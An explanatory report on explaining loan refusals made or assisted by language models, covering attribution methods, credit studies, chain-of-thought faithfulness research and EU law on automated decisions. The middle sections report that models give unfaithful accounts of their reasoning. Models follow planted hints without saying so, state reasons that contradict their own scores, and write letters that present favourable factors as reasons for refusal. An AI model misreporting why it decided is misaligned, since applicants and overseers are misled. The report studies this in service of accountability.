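If faithfulness is a matter of degree, a lender might hope to measure it and choose the best explanation. Shanklin and colleagues show why that is harder than it sounds. They start with three existing criteria, each of which involves changing the inputs and rerunning the model:

- Infidelity is the error an explanation makes when its numbers serve to predict how the score will move, so less is better.
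- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the factors named in the explanation remain. A small fall is better, because it means those factors were enough.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the named factors are taken away. Here a large fall is better.

The proof that these can conflict uses an invented model with four inputs, which gives the case in question a score of 20. In a lending version, a higher score would mean stronger support for refusal. Three rival explanations assign different weights to the inputs, and each names the two inputs with the highest weights:

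| Weights for inputs 1 to 4 | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of changing any single input, but the two inputs it names produce almost none of the score on their own.

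A constructed example proves that such conflicts are possible but doesn't show how often they occur with real credit models. Knowing the cause of the conflicts is more useful to a lender. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and found that they are based on different interpretations of what an explanation means. "Utilisation and a missed payment" could mean that the refusal depended on those two factors, or that they would have been enough for a refusal whatever else the application contained. Someone has to decide which meaning is intended before the explanation can be checked, so a vendor's assurance that its explanations are "faithful" means little unless the vendor names the test.

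The law and purpose of adverse action notices can settle some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed in 2022 and the bank later applied to patent. The method groups related inputs into factors, calculates their Shapley values against an approved reference applicant, and gives the factors with the largest values as reasons. In the bank's illustration, the reference is a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the cut-off, because the letter should show the applicant where they fell short of approval. That seems to be good practice, but the commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, so a lender that uses a more distant reference isn't necessarily breaking the rule.

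How to treat joint effects remains an open problem. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice by dividing it among the factors, but the need to help applicants find the errors that hurt them most is a reason not to divide it. Regulation B doesn't require a lender to divide the effect, since a notice doesn't have to state how much each factor contributed.

### How explanation tools performed on credit files

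The fullest test of these tools on consumer credit is older and involves no language models. Blattner, Stark and colleagues ran it for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, with Stanford's business school, and reported it in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They trained several models on American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and sampled 3,000 applicants for whom a boosted-tree model predicted more than a 10% chance of default. Five companies that sell explanation tools then named four drivers of each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools.

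Most of the tools used SHAP, software that approximates Shapley values. The others used LIME, which creates slightly altered copies of an application, scores them with the complex model, and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the scores. The copies most like the original count most in the fit. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation, so LIME works well only where a simple model can closely approximate the complex one for applications similar to the original.

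Nobody knew the true drivers, so Blattner and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. For each refused applicant, they found the applicant most similar on the four drivers a tool had named and checked whether the model had refused that person too. If it had not, some other driver must have mattered. They also counted how many of the four drivers two tools of the same type both named.

| Method | Similar applicant accepted: logistic regression | Similar applicant accepted: complex models | Shared drivers out of four: logistic regression | Shared drivers out of four: complex models |
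|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful factors first | 9% | 4% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Four random factors | 27% | 33% | | |

SHAP performed well on complex models, while LIME did little better than chance. But two of the SHAP tools did markedly worse on these models than the four that put the most harmful factors first. Those two ranked factors by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so they could list a factor that had helped the applicant.

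Even the good tools disagreed on about half of the drivers. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because one tool may pick 30-day delinquencies and another 60-day delinquencies, and a letter would describe both as late payments. Grouping the inputs by what they described raised agreement among the better SHAP tools from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four. Many applicants' letters would still depend on the lender's choice of software.

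In a second test, the team improved the four named factors and reran the model. With the better SHAP tools, this lowered the chance of default that complex models predicted by only 4 percentage points on average and brought 13% of the applicants under the threshold for approval. Improving random factors had almost no effect, so the tools did choose better than chance. But a model with hundreds of inputs gives each a small weight, so four of them can rarely account for a refusal.

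Blattner and colleagues also asked companies for counterfactuals, meaning changes, ideally no more than four, that could get each applicant approved within a year. The proposals for logistic regression averaged eight changes and would have won approval for 80% of applicants, compared with 62 changes and 36% for boosted trees. Many of the changes were larger than any in the historical data. For about 35% of applicants, the changes had no factor in common with the drivers that the same company had named. That figure probably overstates the gap, because closely related inputs counted as different, but it is good evidence that the two kinds of explanation often differ in practice.

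The study's major limitation is that nobody could test the last step, in which a lender turns technical drivers into the words of a letter, because the credit bureau required the team to mask some of the inputs' names. Later that year, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) described an unresolved debate about whether explanations calculated after the fact are good enough for compliance, or whether lenders should use only simpler models.

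### Attribution on a text prompt

All these methods assume a list of inputs that the lender can change one by one. A language model receives tokens, and "82%" may be split into two or three of them. The digit "8" alone doesn't explain a refusal, so the lender must first decide which stretches of text form a single factor. That is easy with five separate fields but harder with six months of bank transactions. The lender has to decide, for example, whether a late-night purchase at a petrol station counts as travel, food or neither, and the attributions depend on that decision.

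Removing a factor can also break the sentence that contains it. Deleting "82%" from the earlier prompt leaves "The applicant is using of their card limits and missed a payment four months ago." If the score changes, the cause may be the missing figure or the broken sentence.

Chen and Guo replace phrases with neutral text instead of deleting them. They tested FinBERT, a small language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, and the neutral sentence "The company reported financial statement for this year" scored −0.04. Shapley values divided the difference of 0.98 into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the time period. This result is sensible, but the tone rating of one sentence is far easier to explain than a credit decision. The neutral sentence is also ungrammatical, which shows how hard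 it can be to find a natural replacement for a phrase.

At least for numerical fields, a lender can do better by replacing "82%" with utilisation figures from real borrowers just above the cut-off, so that every prompt remains a normal sentence. This approximates the commentary's first comparison for a language-model scorer.

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of factors. For a single comparison borrower, that means 32 prompts for five factors and over a million for twenty. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number for loan applications with 21 inputs by sampling four orderings instead of all of them and summarising the comparison group in five typical profiles. This took about 440 model runs per applicant. A lender needs the calculation only for people it refuses, and 440 short prompts should be affordable for most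 loans. Naudot and colleagues point out that the cost could become an obstacle with models that generate long reasoning before each answer.

Randomness is a separate problem. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The formula uses the score for each combination several times. Naudot and colleagues prove that if the model is rerun for each use, the Shapley values may no longer add up to the difference they are meant to explain. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it makes the values add up, but it also makes the model look more consistent than it is. Calculating the score from token probabilities, as in the earlier example, mostly avoids the problem, but a lender that uses an outside company's model can do this only if the company provides the probabilities.

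AlMarri and colleagues applied their method to four small open models from 2024 and compared the results with Shapley values for boosted trees trained on the same loans. The two rankings of factors were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.15 on a scale where 1 means identical order. The two sets of attributions agreed on whether a factor raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A language model may really weigh the factors differently, so this disagreement isn't evidence that the attributions were unfaithful. The language models were also poor at the task, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.67, and current ones may well behave more like the trees. But the disagreement does rule out scoring applicants with a language model and taking the reasons from a conventional model that is easier to explain.

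Attribution can also miss a cause, because it divides the score only among the things the lender varies. If every prompt in the calculation uses the same JSON layout and field names, neither gets a share. A scorecard gives the same points whether its column is called "credit utilisation" or "x1", but a language model's score can depend on the name. AlMarri and colleagues suggest replacing the names with neutral labels and varying the order and punctuation of the fields to see whether scores and attributions change.

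### Looking inside the model

A lender with access to a model's weights could try to see what the model computes instead of only varying the prompt. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature might become active whenever a text mentions late payments. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature, which they call steering, and see how the output changes.

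Recent results suggest that SHAP's ratings of a model's internal features aren't yet a reliable source of reasons for credit decisions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's ratings of 116 internal features with the effects of steering them. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance correlated at about 0.26 with their real effects. The correlation was practically zero for direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Some error in the order of reasons is tolerable in a credit letter, but if the direction is wrong, the letter could give something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

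*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a similar weakness in features. Features that looked important from correlations were often only partly responsible for the output, and those that responded most selectively to a single idea often didn't have the largest effect. A lender that found a highly active "missed payment" feature for a refused applicant would therefore still have to change the missed payment in the prompt and rerun the model before giving it as a reason.

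## Reasons written by language models

A lender could ask the language model that scored an application for its reasons, or it could score with boosted trees, calculate attributions and have a language model turn them into a letter. Both methods give the applicant a few fluent sentences, but only the second gives the lender attributions to check them against. To check the first kind of explanation, the lender would also have to measure what drove the score.

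### Asking the model that made the decision

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. Each prompt listed 21 facts about a loan, and the model had to give a probability of repayment, then a short explanation. The models had not been trained on the task and saw no solved examples.

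Language models generate text from beginning to end, and the model gave its probability before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the probability. AlMarri and colleagues therefore checked the explanations against SHAP values, which they calculated for 250 loans.

For the detailed check they used a simpler question, asking each model whether a named input affects an application positively, negatively or not at all. All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. In Gemma's scores, however, high ratios seemed to raise the predicted chance of repayment. A lender that relied on Gemma's answer could tell an applicant that they were refused for a high ratio when the ratio had helped them.

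They found that contradiction for one of the two inputs they examined closely. For the other, LendingClub's sub-grade, the models' answers matched their scores. The SHAP values were rough estimates, and they asked the models about inputs in general rather than about individual applicants. So the study shows that a model's stated reasons can conflict with its scores, but not how often they do.

The language models' lower accuracy is a more basic obstacle. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program trained on about 317,000 of these loans, had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma, 0.65 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. Combining Gemma with LightGBM gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

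Other studies found similar gaps. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave a language model records of credit card customers and a few solved cases. The model's AUC was 0.72, against 0.79 for a random forest, although the model caught more of the defaults. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model with a simple prompt scored 0.505, no better than chance, while boosted trees scored 0.643. Training on credit data helps. *LendNova* (2026), a language model built to predict default, came within 3.63% of an industrial baseline's AUC.

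The strongest models of late 2026 would probably beat the small ones that AlMarri and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether they would beat boosted trees, which learned from hundreds of thousands of outcomes at the same lender. Better general reasoning doesn't supply that information.

Datta and Prahallad closed most of the gap by putting a trained classifier's predicted probability into the prompt, which raised the language model's AUC from 0.72 to 0.78. But this makes the denial letter harder to write. If the classifier's probability led to the denial, the lender can't just give that as the reason, because Regulation B doesn't accept failure to reach a qualifying score. The lender would have to explain the classifier as well.

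The LendingClub models have a similar problem. The most influential input for all three was the loan's grade, LendingClub's own rating. A perfectly faithful letter would have to name the grade, and that comes close to telling applicants that they did not meet the lender's internal standards.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning can influence the answer. That makes it more likely to be the real explanation than reasons written afterward, but it may still omit some of what influenced the answer.

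Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switched to A, the hint had presumably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint, but often it did not. In a credit prompt, the equivalent might be a branch employee's note that the applicant seemed nervous.

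Anthropic later wrote in reports on its newer models that such tests had stopped working because the models hardly used the hints any more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed this in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. Redwood tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow them and rarely acknowledged doing so.

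All thirty models acknowledged following a wrong hint more often than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap came from questions the models could solve on a second try without a hint, but a gap of 19 points remained when the researchers removed those questions. If credit decisions work the same way, a model might be least likely to mention an improper input when that input predicts repayment.

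These figures are uncertain. The newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary may omit something that the full reasoning included. The results also depend on which model judges the text. The same transcripts received much lower faithfulness scores when the judge was Claude 3 Opus than when it was Claude Opus 4.8. Redwood also could not reproduce Anthropic's original numbers for DeepSeek-R1.

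Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites tests in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and justify each answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it in the answer without saying so. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would then follow a calculation that the model did not use.

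Another approach is to delete a step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models. For most of them, removing any one step usually left the answer unchanged, which suggests that the answer did not depend on the written steps. OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception. On five of six tasks, removing a step changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time. On maths problems, removing a step changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer about half the time.

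Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful seems to depend on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not get the answer without it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found reasoning models considerably more faithful than other models, though that work used only one kind of hint.

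This is a problem for credit scoring because a model can judge a short application without writing anything, as the earlier example with token probabilities showed. The task is more like rating the tone of a sentence than solving a maths problem, so the reasoning a model writes is more likely to have no effect on its decision.

The best evidence that language models can report their own reasons comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025). Models in the study learned through fine-tuning to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they chose between, and they reported those weights fairly accurately when asked. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for decisions the models had not learned through fine-tuning. Weights on attributes are much like the points on a scorecard, so a credit-scoring model may also be able to report its own reasons. A lender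 could try to train its scorer in the same way, but it would still have to check that the reports were right for individual applicants.

### True reasons that leave something out

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies explanations that are correct but incomplete. The decisions followed fixed rules, so the true reasons were known exactly, and language models only had to explain the decisions. The rules covered access to computer systems and eligibility for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, but not credit.

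In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. But if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models and checked whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. When several rules had been broken, it could for 92% to 99% of explanations from the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and for 23% to 70% of those from open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. With four or more independent reasons, even the commercial models averaged only 84%. More reasoning helped some of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% on these harder cases. The study included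 some of the strongest models of late 2026, so outdated technology doesn't explain the weakness.

Many lenders use fixed rules, such as a minimum income, alongside their scoring models. If an applicant failed two rules and either alone was enough for a refusal, both were presumably principal reasons. A letter that gives only one is therefore probably legally incomplete as well as unhelpful.

A second language model may not catch the omission. When Arunkumar V asked three models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, and the marks hardly distinguished the useful ones from the rest. But when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna gave a useful explanation a higher mark than a useless one about 97% of the time.

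Simple instructions also help. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal improved all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Giving three small models the complete list of reasons brought them to 95% on average.

A language-model scorer can't use that last remedy, because it has no list of rules to put in the prompt. Even Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the study, fell from 97% to 58% when it had to explain a decision without the rules in its prompt.

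### Turning attributions into prose

Language models copy a list of reasons very accurately when given one, but are poor at guessing the reasons themselves. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on LendingClub loans. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on 24 inputs and ranked the inputs by their influence on each of 500 predictions. When the prompt contained the ranking, the language models reproduced it with one error in 3,000 attempts. The error, "past 2 months" instead of "past 2 years", was small, but in a letter it would have been a false statement about the applicant's record.

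Next, Geng and colleagues withheld the ranking. The language models were given the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and were asked to name the four inputs that mattered most. They averaged between 0.3 and 0.9 correct inputs out of four, depending on the models involved, compared with 0.7 for random picks. Including two solved examples in the prompt raised the best average to about two correct inputs for logistic regression and 1.5 for boosted trees.

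Better language models probably won't solve this, because the prompt contained nothing about how the scoring model worked. The language models could only name factors that usually matter in lending. A lender that asks a chatbot why its boosted-tree model rejected an applicant will likewise get a plausible answer about credit in general.

The results of the copying test are encouraging, but the test was easy because the models only had to return a list of names. A letter has to describe each factor and often its direction, and Pratama and Tseng's system failed at this. In the case they audited, the applicant was 34, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Their scoring model put the chance of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan.

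Phi-2's explanation reversed the effect of three factors, listing the applicant's age, income and venture as negatives, and omitted the size of the loan. Pratama and Tseng think that the model's general associations about credit, such as ventures being speculative, overrode the numbers in the prompt. Phi-2 is very small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and a single case cannot show how often such errors occur.

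Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, provide the missing error rates. They trained a model on each of four datasets, one of them a set of 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s, and selected 100 refused cases from each. Five language models then wrote a letter of up to 250 words for every case. The prompt contained the person's details, the three factors with the largest SHAP values and an explanation of what those values mean. For the German loans, the letters were correct in these percentages of cases:

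| Model | Factor's value | Factor's direction | Factor's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

When the models made mistakes, they usually presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for refusal. Across all four datasets, the two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, did this with 51% to 59% of favourable factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Some of the factors in the German dataset are easy to misread. For example, a credit history labelled "critical" counted in an applicant's favour, as did having no checking account. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly.

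Newer large models will probably do at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its 2% error rate on direction still matters to a lender. Each letter gave three factors, so between 2% and 6% of letters contained a reversed factor. At that rate, a bank that refuses 100,000 similar applicants would send thousands of letters with this error.

Lenders can avoid many of these errors by giving the language model only the factors that hurt the applicant, which are all an adverse action notice needs. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose the three factors with the largest effects in either direction, so the prompts often included favourable ones. Misuse of favourable factors accounted for 86% of the errors in direction. Lenders should probably also leave the rest of the applicant's profile out of the prompt, since a model can pick up other factors from there, as Phi-2 did with age.

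In the German cases, GPT-4o mini's letters named the correct main factor 65% of the time for women and 90% of the time for men. The model tended to name the checking account whether or not it was the main factor, and it was less often the main factor for women. Removing sex from the prompt would not have fixed this, because the difference did not depend on the model having that information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups.

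On a dataset of law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no part to 38% of letters to non-white applicants and 12% of letters to white ones. The statement took up space, so those letters explained less. Withholding race from the model largely solved the problem. US lenders have to include a notice about discrimination in every letter anyway, and they can add it as fixed text.

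Upstart, an American lending platform, describes a more cautious use of language models in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. The company calculates SHAP values, adds them up within groups of similar inputs, such as those about recent credit inquiries, and ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant. A language model drafts the message for each group, and a person edits and approves it. The company can reuse this limited set of messages, so the language model doesn't write a new letter for each applicant.

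Software then checks that the message fits the person. If the message is that balances are too high but low balances hurt this applicant, the system picks a different message. If the applicant didn't provide information about savings, the system gives a lack of information as the reason. Upstart planned to introduce the language-model part by the end of 2024. Upstart gives no error rates, so how well the system works in practice is unknown.

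### Can a scorer that explains itself satisfy Regulation B?

The evidence on models' own explanations suggests an argument that a lender can't lawfully use them:

1. Regulation B requires the reasons in a letter to describe accurately what the lender's system scored.
2. The reasons a language model gives for its score are newly generated text, not a record of how it arrived at the score.
3. Such text often fails to match what drove the score.
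4. The lender can't tell which letters are wrong.
5. Therefore, a lender that takes its reasons from the scorer's own explanation can't comply.

The legal premise is sound, but it concerns only what the letter contains. If the letter lists the right factors, it is accurate even if the lender got them by prompting the model.

The explanation is also not a record of how the model produced the score. An explanation written after the score has no effect on it. Reasoning written before the score can affect it, but the tests with hints and deleted steps show that this reasoning may leave out real causes and include irrelevant steps.

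It is harder to show that language models often give the wrong reasons for their decisions. The credit study by AlMarri and colleagues found one clear contradiction, in a small model from 2024. The research on hints covers much stronger models, but it used exam questions and cues designed to mislead. Plunkett found fairly accurate reports in a setting that resembles credit scoring more closely. None of these studies measured how often a leading model of late 2026 gives the wrong reasons for refusing a loan. However, even a modest error rate is a problem if the lender can't find the errors, because it owes every refused applicant an accurate letter.

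The lender can estimate how much each factor contributed to a score by calculating approximate Shapley values, so the claim that it can't find the reasons is the weakest part of the argument. The calculation took about 440 runs of the model per applicant in the earlier example. It works even with a rented model, provided that the lender can get a score out of it.

The conclusion is too strong, because a lender can comply by measuring what drove each score and sending only reasons that the measurements support. It then no longer needs the model's own account, since the measurements already provide the reasons. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a lender shouldn't send the model's account unchecked.

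Defenders of self-explaining models can reply that human underwriters rationalise too. An underwriter who dislikes an application may refuse it and find a respectable reason afterwards, and the lender usually has only the underwriter's word for which factors mattered. This is a fair objection to a double standard, and it suggests that Regulation B has always left room for some uncertainty about a decision-maker's actual reasons.

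A false reason violates the rule whether an underwriter or a model supplies it, but the lender has less excuse for accepting a model's reasons without testing them. It can give a model the same application 440 times with small changes, which it can't do with an underwriter. A model also repeats its mistakes across every letter it writes, as GPT-4o mini did with checking accounts, whereas different underwriters presumably make different mistakes. However, a repeated mistake is easier to find and correct, and a well-tested model could eventually give more accurate reasons than people do.

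Lenders could also constrain the text by requiring the model to choose from a fixed list of reasons and having software check the result. When a model explains its own score, however, the list guarantees only that the reasons are properly worded, and the model can still choose the wrong reasons.

Constraints work much better when the reasons come from attributions. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: every factor in the letter must be among those supplied, each factor's direction must match its attribution, and the most important factor must appear. If a letter fails any check, the lender sends a standard template instead. These checks would have stopped the faulty letter about the $92,000 loan.

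They do need software that can extract claims from free prose, usually another language model. The one Van den Bulck and colleagues used made no mistakes on 94 of the 100 letters they checked by hand. A lender that chooses from sentences a person has already approved doesn't need this step, and it loses little because Regulation B accepts very short reasons.

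## The right to an explanation in EU law

People who are refused a loan in the European Union may have a right to an explanation under three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs almost any use of personal data. A new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. The AI Act also contains such a right, but applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027. Which law helps an applicant depends on the kind of loan and on how much of the decision a person made.

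### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a lender can breach it even if the applicant never invokes the right or complains.

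A lender may still automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must include the same safeguards.

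Most lenders would probably argue that automated decisions are necessary for the loan contract. That argument is fairly good for a small loan at an online checkout, where the buyer wants an answer in seconds, but weaker for a car loan, where the applicant can wait a day for an underwriter. In the ECB's 2025 workshops, large banks reported that people still made most of their credit decisions, which makes it harder to argue that lenders need full automation. Consent is also a weak basis, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and applicants who must consent or go without the loan have little choice.

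A language model that approves or refuses credit by itself falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, as an automated scorecard would. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when another company produces the score or an employee signs off on it.

### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A lender turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

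The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score could itself be a decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating someone's probability of repayment. The score also affected people significantly, because the German court had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling closes this gap by making the scoring company responsible for its score. Scoring companies now need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce scores that lenders use in this way.

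As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the score counted as a decision because of how the bank used it. The same score might not count as one if the bank treated it as a minor factor among many. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. These companies may therefore fall under the prohibition because of how their customers use the scores, which they may not know.

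A lender's software might send each application to a vendor's language-model scorer and get a number back. If the vendor is a scoring company that chose the data, wrote the prompt and set up the model, it is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If its customers also refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the vendor is itself making automated decisions and owes applicants an explanation.

The vendor might instead rent out a general-purpose model, while the lender writes the prompt and sets the cut-off. In that case the lender is normally the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process the data, and the vendor only follows the lender's instructions. The lender makes the decision and has to explain it, although only the vendor can look inside the model. Other arrangements are harder to classify, such as when a vendor fine-tunes a model on several lenders' loans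 and lets each lender adjust the prompt.

If an employee reviews every low score and accepts 995 out of 1,000, the lender could argue that a human makes the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply. The SCHUFA ruling is a strong reply, since a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases here too. But the CJEU stressed that SCHUFA's case involved three parties. A lender that runs its own scorer has the information that OQ's bank lacked, so the gap in protection is smaller.

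The reply seems stronger. The CJEU's reasoning about a score that plays a "determining role" also applies when one company both produces the score and makes the decision. Otherwise, any lender could avoid the prohibition by having an employee confirm each decision without reviewing it. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. A lender in this position should assume that the article applies.

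A careful reviewer would usually agree with a good model, so high agreement doesn't prove that the reviewer is useless. The lender could test the reviewer by having them judge some applications before seeing the score, or by planting a few wrong scores and checking whether they notice. It should be particularly careful if the model also writes a rationale, since a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

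### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that criticises the proposal, says the new article would allow automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. It says an automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. That would remove the main objection to lenders using contractual necessity to justify automated decisions.

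Member states' governments seem to have resisted the proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, no longer appeared to change the article's structure. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also describes the proposal as gone from that draft. But the text kept changing, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position from June, followed five compromise texts and amended fourteen articles of the GDPR.

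The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Even if the Council's final text leaves Article 22 unchanged, negotiators could bring back the Commission's version in those talks. As of early December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original form.

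### What a lender has to explain under the GDPR

Under Article 15(1)(h), someone affected by an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require lenders to provide the same kind of information unprompted, around the time they obtain the data. At that stage they can only describe how the system works in general, because they haven't scored the applicant yet.

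The leading case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a phone contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The company gave CK a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal, and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule.

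In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result in her case. The company had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

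The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, so it has to be true. The CJEU held that if the actual assessment differed from the result CK had received, the company also had to explain the difference. As in the United States, a plausible account of lending in general isn't enough.

The CJEU suggested one acceptable form of explanation. A national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a lender can produce one for a language model by changing the prompt and running it again. Suppose the invented applicant's score of 0.60 fell short of a cut-off of 0.70. An explanation might read:

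> We gave a language model five facts about you, listed below, and asked it whether you were a good or a bad credit risk. Its answers gave you a score of 0.60, and we approve loans at 0.70 or above. If you had been using 40% of your card limits instead of 82%, your score would have been 0.71. Without the missed payment, it would have been 0.68.

The CJEU held that complexity doesn't release anyone from the duty to explain, but it also rejected formulas and exhaustive descriptions. That leaves an account of what went in, what the lender did with it and how the result depended on it. A lender can give this account for a language-model scorer if it has taken the measurements, even though nobody knows exactly how the model connects card use with default. A critic could still object that the account describes an experiment and not the principles the model applied. Neither of the CJEU's rulings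 concerned a language model, and a national court could ask for more than the results of changing two inputs.

The timing of a request may cause more trouble than the content of the explanation. An applicant can ask for an explanation months after the refusal, when the vendor may have updated or retired the model. Rerunning the prompts on a newer version would not explain the original decision. A lender that rents its model should therefore run the variations when it refuses the application and store the results, even though most applicants may never ask for them.

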